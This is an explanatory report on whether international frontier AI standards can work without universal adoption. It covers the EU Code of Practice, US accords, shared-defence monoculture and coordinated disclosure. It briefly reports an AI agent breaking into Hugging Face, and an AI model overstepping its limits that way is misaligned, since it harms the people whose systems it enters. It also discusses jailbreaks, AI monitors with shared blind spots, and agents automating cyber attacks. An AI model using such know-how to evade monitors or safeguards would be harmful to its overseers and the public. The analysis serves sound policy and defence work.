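# Whether international standards for frontier AI can work when rival developers and states do not adopt them

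## What international frontier AI standards are and who has adopted them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 these are the models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. A standard is an agreed written requirement for how developers build, test, secure or release these models. Standards can be voluntary or legally binding. A standard becomes international when governments or developers in several countries accept it.

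The push for common standards has two motives. Frontier AI can cause harm across borders, since a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid wherever that person lives. Companies would also rather meet one set of requirements than many. At the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked governments to "resist the temptation to splinter", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Some leading developers and states were already refusing particular standards or following their own rules, and critics argue that a standard with such gaps is useless, or even harmful to those who follow it.

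The most advanced models keep changing, so a law needs a fixed proxy for the frontier. The European Union uses training computation, and its rules for models with "systemic risk" start at 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the number of companies above that threshold at 5 to 15 worldwide, few enough that a single refusal matters. These companies also depend on hardware concentrated in very few places. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States accounts for roughly 75% and China for 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. If Washington rejects a standard, other governments cannot make up for it unless American companies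 sign on their own, as many have.

### What people call a standard

The term "international frontier AI standards" can refer to four different things. One is technical standards, which come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where national delegations, including those of China and the United States, negotiate texts together. Their 2023 standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, including how it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews itself. A company can pay an auditor to certify that it follows the standard. The certificate applies to the organisation and sets no limit on its models' capabilities.

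A company safety framework is a document a developer writes for itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, lists capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as skill at cyberattacks, and ties safeguards (measures that prevent or limit harmful use or behaviour) to the level a model reaches in tests. OpenAI can rewrite it at any time. Such frameworks become comparable only when developers measure them against a shared text, and there are signs that this is happening. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI set out how its safety work lines up with the EU's code for general-purpose models.

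Governments also test models, sometimes without an agreed written standard. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has agreements to evaluate models before release. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and the center announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Tanner and colleagues point out that the only purpose it gives for those 30 days is to identify which models the scheme covers. Officials can therefore have access to a model, and even test it, without any agreement on what counts as a pass.

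The EU's AI Act is the main example of binding law for frontier models. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Commission's AI Office can now demand technical documents and run its own evaluations of a model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A package of amendments postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" systems (such as AI for screening job applicants) to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

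Standards also differ in how much they leave to the developer. Prescriptive standards specify the measures a developer must take, while outcome-based standards specify only the result. The AI Act contains both. Its rule that AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks is partly prescriptive, since developers can still choose the marking technique. The Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control, but leaves them to work out how. For guidance, they can turn to the voluntary EU Code of Practice that accompanies the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out concrete practices for managing those risks, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

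### Adopting, complying and being verified

A developer or state adopts a standard by formally accepting it, and complies by doing what it requires. Verification means that other parties check whether it complies. News reports tend to count signatures, which measure only adoption.

The EU code shows how much the three can differ. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), published when the code opened for signature, describes a signature as a signal of intent to adhere. The Commission's *General FAQ* says signatories may need time to put all the measures in place, such as those on cybersecurity. A company listed as a signatory in August 2025 had therefore promised to adhere to the code but might not yet have put every measure in place. A company that does not sign may still comply with the law behind the code, but it has to demonstrate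 this by other means. For the first year, the Commission lacked the power to investigate signatories or non-signatories.

An American agreement has a wider gap between signing and the deadline for standards. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits. By early December the two sides had met to set dates, which The Standard reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by the same date. For most of the four months between signing and the deadline for minimum standards, an auditor would have had little to check a company against.

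### Four actors that the objection runs together

Critics who say that a standard will fail because "others won't follow it" may mean any of four actors, and a remedy for one often doesn't address another.

Developers may adopt standards that their government rejects, especially when they sell abroad. The United States government rejects global AI rules, yet American companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, make up much of the EU code's list of signatories.

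A company can refuse to sign a voluntary standard, as Meta has done with the EU code. In this report, an outsider is a developer or state that has not adopted the standard in question, so Meta is an outsider to the code. Refusing the code does not reduce Meta's legal duties under the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models on the European market whether or not their provider has signed the code.

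A signatory to a standard can cheat, for example by hiding a training run or handing over only the test results that look good. From outside, it looks the same as an honest member. Recruiting more signatories does not prevent this and could make it worse, because someone has to check each new member's conduct too.

Finally, malicious users can exploit models that someone else developed. Such a user may be a criminal or a hostile intelligence service, who talks a well-guarded model out of its safeguards or downloads an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters the developer has published so that anyone can run and modify it. Meta released such a model, Muse Spark Open, in October 2026. Malicious users have no standard to sign, so a standard can reach them only through developers, and they would still exist even if every developer complied.

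A standard can also fail without any non-adopters being involved. In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. OpenAI had signed the EU code in full. Soares reports that OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. The incident is evidence against assuming that adopters are safe and non-adopters are dangerous, but it doesn't show what effect non-adoption has.

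### Who had adopted what by late 2026

Shared standards for frontier developers date back to 2023, when leading American developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July and the G7 published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under its Hiroshima AI Process in October. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies set their own thresholds, and the commitments created no body to check on them. Still, the signatories included developers from the United States, Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China. No Chinese developer is listed as a signatory to either of the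 later texts that companies have signed, the EU code and the White House accord.

| Instrument | Binding? | Who is in | Who is out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | No | 20 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI | DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Every provider that offers such a model in the EU | Developers that stay off the EU market |
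| EU Code of Practice (2025) | No; one way to show compliance with the Act | 21 companies in full; xAI for one chapter | Meta; all Chinese developers |
| Évian proposal for a US-led standards body (June 2026) | Nothing to adopt yet | AI executives who back the idea | China, by the wording of the proposal |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (July 2026) | No; a forum without rules for developers | All 193 member states | No member state |
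| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | An agreement between states; no known requirements for developers | 29 countries, including China, Russia and Brazil | United States, EU states, United Kingdom, Japan, India |
| White House accord (September 2026) | No; "morally binding" | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon; all developers outside the United States |

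The EU code has the most detailed content and is backed by a law. It was published in July 2025 with three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Ten of its twelve commitments are in the safety and security chapter, which applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories. In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories plus xAI, so membership had not grown in the code's first year. Several signatories are small European firms far from the frontier.

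Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter of the code. *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (The Star, 2025) quotes a statement in which xAI said it supported AI safety but found other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and called the copyright provisions an over-reach. The Commission replied that xAI would have to prove compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. This was hardly a refusal of frontier safety standards, since xAI turned down only the two commitments that matter least to frontier safety and accepted the other ten.

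Meta declined to sign any of the code in July 2025, and TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* described it as still refusing in October 2026. Meta executive Joel Kaplan had suggested that the EU's approach to regulation was flawed. The list also has no Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu.

Meta did sign the White House accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes it as a four-point plan within a self-regulatory framework. Of its six signatories, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also signed the EU code in full and xAI in part, while Meta and Nvidia had signed none of it. Whether a developer is an insider or an outsider therefore depends on the text. Meta's conduct fits an objection to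 the European rules better than an objection to standards in general, although it could also reflect a preference for less burdensome texts. The accord is an American arrangement and becomes an international standard only if others adopt it.

The Évian proposal went furthest towards a single body. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told the G7 leaders that the world needs "a U.S.-led standards body", which would ideally cooperate closely with "the international democratic community", a phrase that excludes China. Brookings published an appeal urging the leaders to accept the offer with two changes: governments and civil society should help write the standards, and the standards should be enforceable. Tanner and colleagues' summary of the summit's nine declarations mentions no such body. They note that the leaders' texts did not even refer to the G7's existing scheme, the Hiroshima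 AI Process, under which companies report on their own safety practices.

International AI processes with broader participation have so far had less substantive content. All 193 UN member states could take part in the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The co-chairs of the accompanying scientific panel declined on principle to recommend policies. The United States took part at working level and gave a speech about AI adoption and economic growth. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate beyond that session.

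China has set up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. A report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), gives its aims as international cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and mentions no requirements for developers. The full membership list comes from a less authoritative source, Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, and includes no EU or G7 countries. The Chinese-led and American-led groups do overlap, since Kazakhstan signed in Shanghai three weeks after joining Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on chip and mineral supply chains.

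The clearest refusal by a state came from President Trump, who told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of "SI", his administration's term for advanced AI. He added that "we won't allow that to happen". Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* and Anadolu Agency's Turkish-language *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* both report the statement. Trump also acknowledged in the speech that the technology has "some bad elements" that need careful management, and he was due to discuss AI with President Xi later that day. A day earlier, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney had told the meeting that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk".

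A binding worldwide standard with American participation looks out of reach while Trump holds to the position he stated at APEC, but voluntary or US-led arrangements may still be possible. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* notes that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains four days before the speech. The White House accord was less than two months old at the time. Washington might accept a body of the kind that Hassabis described if it saw the body as American rather than "globalist", though Trump's speech does not settle whether it would.

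### The objection as four claims

The objection is that common standards weaken those who follow them and leave everyone else free. It combines four claims that rest on different facts, so some may be true and others false. Only the last two depend on some developers or states not adopting the standards.

1. Common defences are easier to attack. If many developers take the same safeguards from a published text, an attacker can study the text, work out one method and use it against all of them. The actor here is the malicious user, so the claim would keep its force even under universal adoption. It applies mainly to prescriptive standards, which lead developers to install the same measures.

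2. Tests can be gamed. A developer may train a model to do well on the particular tests that a standard sets, or choose which results to report, and so pass without being safe. Outcome-based standards are the more exposed, because they rely on a test to show that the developer has achieved the result. Whoever drafts a standard may therefore escape the problem of predictable defences only by leaning harder on tests.

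3. Compliance costs the race. Testing, security and delayed releases take money and time. A rival that skips them pulls ahead, and a developer that expects this may decline to sign, or sign and quietly do less.

4. Outsiders release what others withhold. Suppose that every complying developer locks away a dangerous capability and one outsider later publishes an open-weight model that has it. Malicious users will go to the open model, and the safeguards everywhere else will have bought only the time by which that outsider trailed the frontier.

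## Whether shared, published defences are easier to attack

The claim that shared defences are easier to attack assumes that the standard is public, that an adversary can prepare against it in private, and that it leads many developers to use the same defence. If all three are true, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of those developers.

The full argument is a reconstruction from points that different people made for different purposes. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI safety researchers should help to write technical standards. They listed "a built-in preference for uniformity over experimentation" among the drawbacks, but did not connect it with attackers. A commenter raised a worry about competition, objecting that standards could slow the most responsible developers while the least responsible ignored them. The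 idea that identical systems share one fatal flaw comes from computer security, while the idea that defenders should not tell the enemy their plans is much older.

Real standards fit these premises only loosely. O'Keefe and colleagues note that technical standards often cost hundreds of dollars each, though that would hardly stop an intelligence service. A public text may also reveal very little about the defences. The EU code leaves most of the engineering to developers, so an attacker who reads it learns little more than that the signatories have safeguards, which he would have guessed. Preparing in private is also harder than it sounds. If a model runs on its developer's servers, an attacker has to send requests there to test an attack, and the developer can notice and close the account. To practise unseen, he needs a working copy of the defence, which a written requirement doesn't give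 him.

Publishing defences is also different from making them uniform. Ten developers could share one secret filter, or each could publish a different one. It matters which of the two the argument depends on, because keeping defences secret would address the risk from publication, while using different defences would address the risk from uniformity.

### What an attacker gains from reading the standard

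A well-known principle in computer security is that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, the second of which was that the system must not require secrecy and that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

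The principle works for ciphers because a key is hard to guess and easy to replace. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. A machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need roughly 10^19 years to try them all, and knowing exactly how the cipher works gives an attacker no better starting point. Kerckhoffs's third rule asked that the correspondents be able to change the key at will. Petitcolas generalises the two rules to say that any secret is a potential source of breakage, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

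AI safeguards have no equivalent of a cryptographic key. A developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters that screen requests and responses. The protection depends on how the model and filters respond to every request anyone might send, and nobody can list those requests in advance. Developers keep some details secret, such as how sensitive a filter is. But an attacker can learn something about these by watching how the model responds, and if a secret leaks, the developer has to retrain or readjust the system, which takes much more work than choosing a new key. Only half of Kerckhoffs's principle therefore applies. Developers should design safeguards on the assumption that attackers know the method, but they have no guarantee that publishing it is harmless.

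Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" And What They Mean for Transparent AI*, grant that hiding a well-built system may make it harder to attack, since the attacker must first find out how it works. But they object to secrecy as the main protection, because it creates false confidence and keeps away outsiders who would have found and reported the flaws. They add that a preference for openness doesn't require anyone to disclose every detail.

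Whether to disclose a detail depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts cases by how much disclosure tells attackers that they would not otherwise have learned and how much it helps defenders. Open-source programmers publish their code because they expect this to help defenders a lot and attackers very little. An army keeps its minefields secret because disclosure would mostly help attackers. When both effects are large, it makes sense to share the information only among defenders.

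Some parts of an AI standard would be safer to publish than others. A rule that developers must test models before release for their ability to help with biological weapons gives attackers nothing they can use. A detailed record of what one company's filter misses would help other companies fix their own filters, but it would help attackers at least as much, so companies should share it confidentially. The exact measures a company uses to protect its model's parameters from theft are closer to the layout of a minefield, which defenders keep secret.

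Swire also explains that secrecy works best against a first attack, when the attacker has one try and no chance to learn. It works badly when attackers can probe a defence repeatedly with little effort, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. They can probe a public chatbot in the same way, so keeping the standard secret would protect its safeguards for a while, but probably not for long.

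However, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, make a serious case that AI researchers should not assume openness will help defenders as it does in software security. Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders because programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The flaw was inherent in master-key systems, so the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

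How easily an AI safeguard can be fixed depends partly on who runs the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change a filter for all users at once, so a fix reaches them even faster than a software update would. Safeguards on an open-weight model are harder to fix than locks, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Some weaknesses may be so fundamental to how models learn that a superficial change won't remove them.

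Shevlane and Dafoe also consider who could use what a publication reveals. Most of the benefit goes to people who can use a method but could not have discovered it, since more capable attackers would have found it anyway and the least capable can't apply it. A general requirement would give these people almost no help, but a detailed account of a safeguard and its gaps could help them a lot. The predictability argument therefore has some force against a standard that detailed. But attackers have not needed one so far. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers consistently find ways past the safeguards of even the most advanced models.

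### Public rules with a secret draw

A defender can use game theory to publish a defence without making it predictable. Suppose the defender has two targets, worth 2 and 1, and one guard. An attacker watches for as long as he likes and then attacks one target. If the guard is there, the attack fails. Otherwise the defender loses the target's value.

A defender who always guards the first target loses 1, because the attacker goes to the second. Always guarding the second target is worse, because the defender then loses 2.

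The defender can instead choose the guard's position at random each day, guarding the first target with probability p. An attack succeeds when the guard is at the other target, so the expected damage is 2 × (1 − p) at the first target and p at the second. The attacker picks the target with the larger expected damage, so the defender does best by making the two equal, with p = 2/3. The expected loss is then 2/3 whichever target the attacker chooses. The defender can publish this probability without helping the attacker, because knowing it doesn't give him a better choice.

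A defender who chooses at random also has to use the right odds. One who tosses a fair coin still loses 1 on average, because the attacker goes for the first target and finds it unguarded half the time.

The security depends entirely on keeping the day's draw secret. If the attacker learns where the guard is standing, he goes to the other target. The defender then loses 1 two times in three and 2 one time in three, for an average of 4/3, which is worse than with the fixed guard whom everyone could see. The draw serves the same purpose as the key in Kerckhoffs's cipher, as a small secret that the defender replaces daily.

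Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using this idea in 2007. A University of Southern California program called ARMOR scheduled their vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and their dog patrols in the terminals. It gave more weight to more valuable targets but otherwise randomised the schedules, so someone who watched for months might learn the odds but could not tell where the next checkpoint would be. The police could evidently work with such a system, but attacks on airports are so rare that it is much harder to know whether it deterred anyone.

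A frontier AI standard could use the same method wherever only some cases can be checked. Its published rules might require auditors to examine one in five of a developer's internal test records, or human reviewers to look at a fixed share of conversations about dangerous biology. The selection would stay secret, so the developer or user would know the rule but not when it applied.

Randomness is much less useful when an attacker can try again. Suppose a check stops two attempts in three, independently each time, and the attacker faces no penalty for failing. The chance that ten attempts all fail is (2/3)^10, or less than 2%. The attacker in the airport game had only one attempt. An AI service resembles that game only if attackers are penalised when caught, for example because the developer closes the account and tells other developers about it. Where a filter can check every request, there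 is no reason to switch it on at random.

### One design or ten

Suppose that ten developers each face a 10% chance that their safeguards have a serious flaw. If each builds its own safeguards and the flaws are independent, the chance that none has a serious flaw is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so an attacker who tries all ten has about a 65% chance of finding at least one flawed developer. The chance that all ten are flawed is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same design, either all of them are flawed or none is, so the chance that at least one is flawed and the chance that all are flawed are both 10%.

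Real developers would share some parts of their defences and not others. The middle row of the table assumes that each developer uses a shared component with a 5% chance of a flaw and a separate component of its own with a chance of about 5.3%, so the total chance for each developer stays at 10%.

| Arrangement | At least one developer flawed | All ten flawed | Average number flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
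| Ten independent designs | 65% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 |
| One common component, ten separate parts | 45% | 5% | 1 |
| One shared design | 10% | 10% | 1 |

The average number of flawed developers is the same in every row. Uniformity only changes how likely developers are to fail together, and whether that is bad depends on what the attacker wants.

Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it, so ten models with different defences give them ten chances instead of one. The predictability argument therefore leads to the wrong conclusion for this kind of misuse, which is the main concern of frontier safety standards.

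Other harms grow with the number of developers who fail at the same time, and for these, ten independent designs are far safer than one shared design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that services in healthcare, finance and education depend on a small number of models, so one fault can spread through several sectors. If every developer had to withdraw its model in the same week, hospitals and banks could not switch to a competitor. Security teams that use AI to repair their own systems might also lose that help just when they needed it.

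The calculation holds each developer's risk at 10%, and critics can fairly question that. A flaw in a shared design would expose more models, so more people will look for one. But for an attacker who needs only one model, a shared design would need a 65% chance of a serious flaw to be as useful as ten separate ones. Uniformity could also lower the risk if the weaker developers copied the stronger, because an attacker who is free to choose goes to the weakest. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to get reliably past the safeguards of four leading models. The highest estimate was more than a hundred times the lowest. The estimates cover only those four models and assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools, but a gap that wide probably doesn't come from the choice of tools alone.

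If an eleventh developer does not adopt the standard and has no safeguards, an attacker who needs only one model is certain to succeed, whether or not the other ten share a design. The only remaining obstacle is the difference in capability between the outsider's model and the rest. The main disadvantage of a shared design is then the risk that all the models using it fail at once, and an outsider with a different design and decent safeguards would reduce that risk.

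### Software monoculture

Security specialists have argued about uniformity for more than twenty years. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Daniel Geer and six colleagues warned that the dominance of Microsoft's products had made the world's computers a monoculture, like a field planted with a single crop. One attack could spread through nearly identical machines, just as one disease can destroy such a field. The report was published by a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors, which made it easy to criticise but doesn't affect whether its reasoning was sound.

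Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider gave a better answer in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). They argued that monoculture helps against the many attacks that exploit badly configured systems, because administrators find one kind of system easier to set up and maintain than several. But it worsens attacks on errors in the software itself, and against those they recommended automated diversity. Operating systems can arrange a program's memory differently on each machine, so that an attack written for one copy often fails on the next. The machines can still run the same software, and its design can be public, because only each machine's memory layout has to stay secret.

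*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) raises the same problem for AI and also leaves open whether it must get worse. If a few AI systems write much of the world's code or run many of its defences, the same patterns will appear everywhere. But a few operating systems, cloud companies and antivirus firms already dominate computer security, so AI would not be replacing a diverse set of systems. People could also instruct an AI system to vary what it produces.

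Such instructions may not work. In the 1980s the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write the same program independently, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a modern repetition by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in which AI coding agents produced 48 versions of the same program. The versions came from 23 models and were written in three programming languages, but they still shared substantial failures. Everyone who attempts a task seems to make mistakes on its difficult parts. So if a standard has each developer write its own implementation, those implementations will be less independent than assumed in the 65% row of the table.

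Adding more monitors runs into the same limit. Suppose that N monitors each estimate how suspicious an activity is, with error variance v, and that any two of their errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is v × (r + (1 − r)/N). If r is zero, the variance approaches zero as monitors are added. If r is 0.2, ten monitors reduce the variance to 0.28v, and no number of monitors can reduce it below 0.2v. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calls the result a "defensive monoculture", in which AI monitors built on one underlying model share a blind spot that adding more of them does not remove.

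AI models also become similar for reasons unrelated to safety standards. Developers often train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, a process called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measured how many distinct attacks it takes to defeat a given share of a group of models. Groups distilled from the same model took fewer attacks to defeat. In one experiment, this measure of the group's resistance fell by 15% while the models' average individual resistance fell by about 5%, so testing the models one at a time would have missed most of the change.

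This is good evidence that AI models can share weaknesses, but weaker evidence against standards. The models in the experiment became alike because they shared training material, which no standard had required them to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that even separately developed models may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. A regulator who wanted to protect diversity might achieve more by asking where a model's training data came from than by refusing to write a standard. The 2025 edition of the report suggests that more technical standards could help to find and reduce single points of failure, though at significant cost.

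### When searching for flaws becomes cheap

Secrecy and variety protect a defender partly by making attacks take more work. An attacker facing ten designs may have to search all ten for weaknesses. That is a real obstacle if each search takes a skilled team several months, but a smaller one if AI systems can do the searching.

Results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, suggest that newer AI models can complete more of a cyber attack with the same amount of computing. Its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Given equal computing, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April 2026 the institute reported that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview,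 had finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

The simulated network was easier to attack than most real companies' networks would be. Nobody was defending it during the attack, the models weren't penalised for actions that would have set off alarms, and the designers had made sure that a successful attack was possible. Skill at attacking computer networks also may not carry over to defeating the safeguards on an AI model. The results still show that a long attack now requires far less human effort, which weakens the case for relying on obscurity or on variety alone, but they don't show that AI can now find the flaws in any published defence.

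Defenders can use the same tools on their own systems, and sharing a design helps them here. Ten developers with the same design can search for flaws together and all benefit from each one found, whereas with different designs each would have to search alone.

### Floors and yardsticks

A standard can set a minimum without prescribing a design. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with its leaderboard, lists kinds of attack that a frontier model should withstand, based on defences that at least some developers already run. Developers can meet it in any way that works and add any other defences they like. FAR.AI stresses that a model that meets the standard may still be insecure, while one that doesn't has weaknesses that competitors have already dealt with.

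An attacker who reads a published minimum standard learns which attacks are likely to fail. He may also infer that developers have put less work into everything the standard leaves out, so the predictability argument still has some force. Revising the standard often and treating it as the bottom layer of several would address this. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes how developers already combine training, filters and monitoring after release, so that one layer can make up for weaknesses in another. This only works if the layers don't all share the same weakness. A sensible standard would therefore require developers to show that their layers fail in different circumstances, and give less weight to the number of layers.

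Standards can also specify how to measure defences without specifying the defences themselves. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether a safeguard is effective or to compare it with another company's, and makes seven recommendations. Developers would report results on shared tests, including how often their safeguards block harmless questions, since a filter that refuses everything prevents misuse but makes the model useless. They would report separately on each way of offering the model, because a company may give vetted customers a version with fewer restrictions. They would say in advance how the safeguards will tighten as the model's biological skills grow, and would reassess them when someone finds a new flaw.

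Under a scheme like this, developers could each keep their own design, and the public could still see which was weakest. GovAI admits that existing evaluations focus on the model and largely neglect the controls around it, such as who gets access and what the developer monitors after release. Developers would also have an incentive to tune their systems to pass a common test.

### Repairing a flaw together

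A shared flaw does less harm if everyone can fix it quickly. In the example of the ten developers, the average number with a flaw is one, whether or not they share a design. If each flaw stays open for the same number of days, the average total exposure is also equal. A shared design reduces that exposure if a joint repair is faster than ten separate ones, which it often should be, since one team's fix can serve everybody. However, all ten developers are exposed together until the fix arrives.

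The screening of DNA orders is a real case. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. This screening is one of the few barriers between a design on a computer and a physical toxin or virus. A team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft found that AI protein design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the software often missed. Several screening tools had this weakness, though to different degrees.

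Before publishing, the team informed the makers of the screening software and government agencies in confidence, and they worked together on repairs for months. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* appeared in *Science* in October 2025. After the repairs, the screening tools caught on average about 97% of the altered sequences that the team thought most likely to work. The article omits the most sensitive data and methods, and an international biosecurity organisation decides who may see them.

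The case supports the reply. The products had different designs but the same weakness, so variety had not protected their makers. Confidential cooperation then fixed most of the weakness before the public heard of it. But about 3% of the most worrying sequences still got through, and the researchers worked only on computers, without making the proteins to test whether they functioned. The repair also works only for companies that install it. Some DNA suppliers don't screen orders at all, and a determined buyer could go to one of them.

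Frontier AI developers have no process as orderly. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer outside researchers any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. For the most dangerous subjects, those routes require confidentiality agreements so broad that a researcher who finds a flaw common to several companies' models may not be free to warn the others. Each company also grades the severity of reports by its own, mostly unpublished criteria and has a reason to grade low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both reported flaws to developers and write partly from frustration, but they give specific examples.

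They propose a clearing house, an independent body that would collect reports, grade them on one scale, warn every affected developer at once and allow publication after a fixed time for repairs. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has done similar work for software since 1988, taking reports of flaws and arranging fixes among the companies concerned. Some parts are in place for AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has brokered an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about flaws. Anthropic has published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it drew up with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. In July 2026 researchers at several American universities released a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into the CERT process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can ignore the reports it sends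 them.

A clearing house would itself be worth attacking, since its files would list flaws that nobody had yet fixed. It would also have to decide what to tell developers that have refused the standard. Such a developer may have the same flaws as the others, and if nobody warns it, its users stay exposed and attackers can target them instead. If the clearing house does warn it, the details pass to a company, and possibly to a government, that has not promised to keep them secret. Such an exchange would be delicate between the United States and China, though *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) concludes that shared protocols may be among the safer subjects for rivals to cooperate on. The clearing house could also send the developer a fix without describing the flaw. That would work for some filters, but a skilled engineer can often infer the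 flaw from the fix.

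## How a developer can pass a standard's tests without being safe

Nobody can observe safety directly, so a standard has to measure something that stands in for it, such as the computation used to train a model or the share of dangerous requests it refuses. Developers need to know the measure in advance to meet it, but they can then improve their results without improving safety. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

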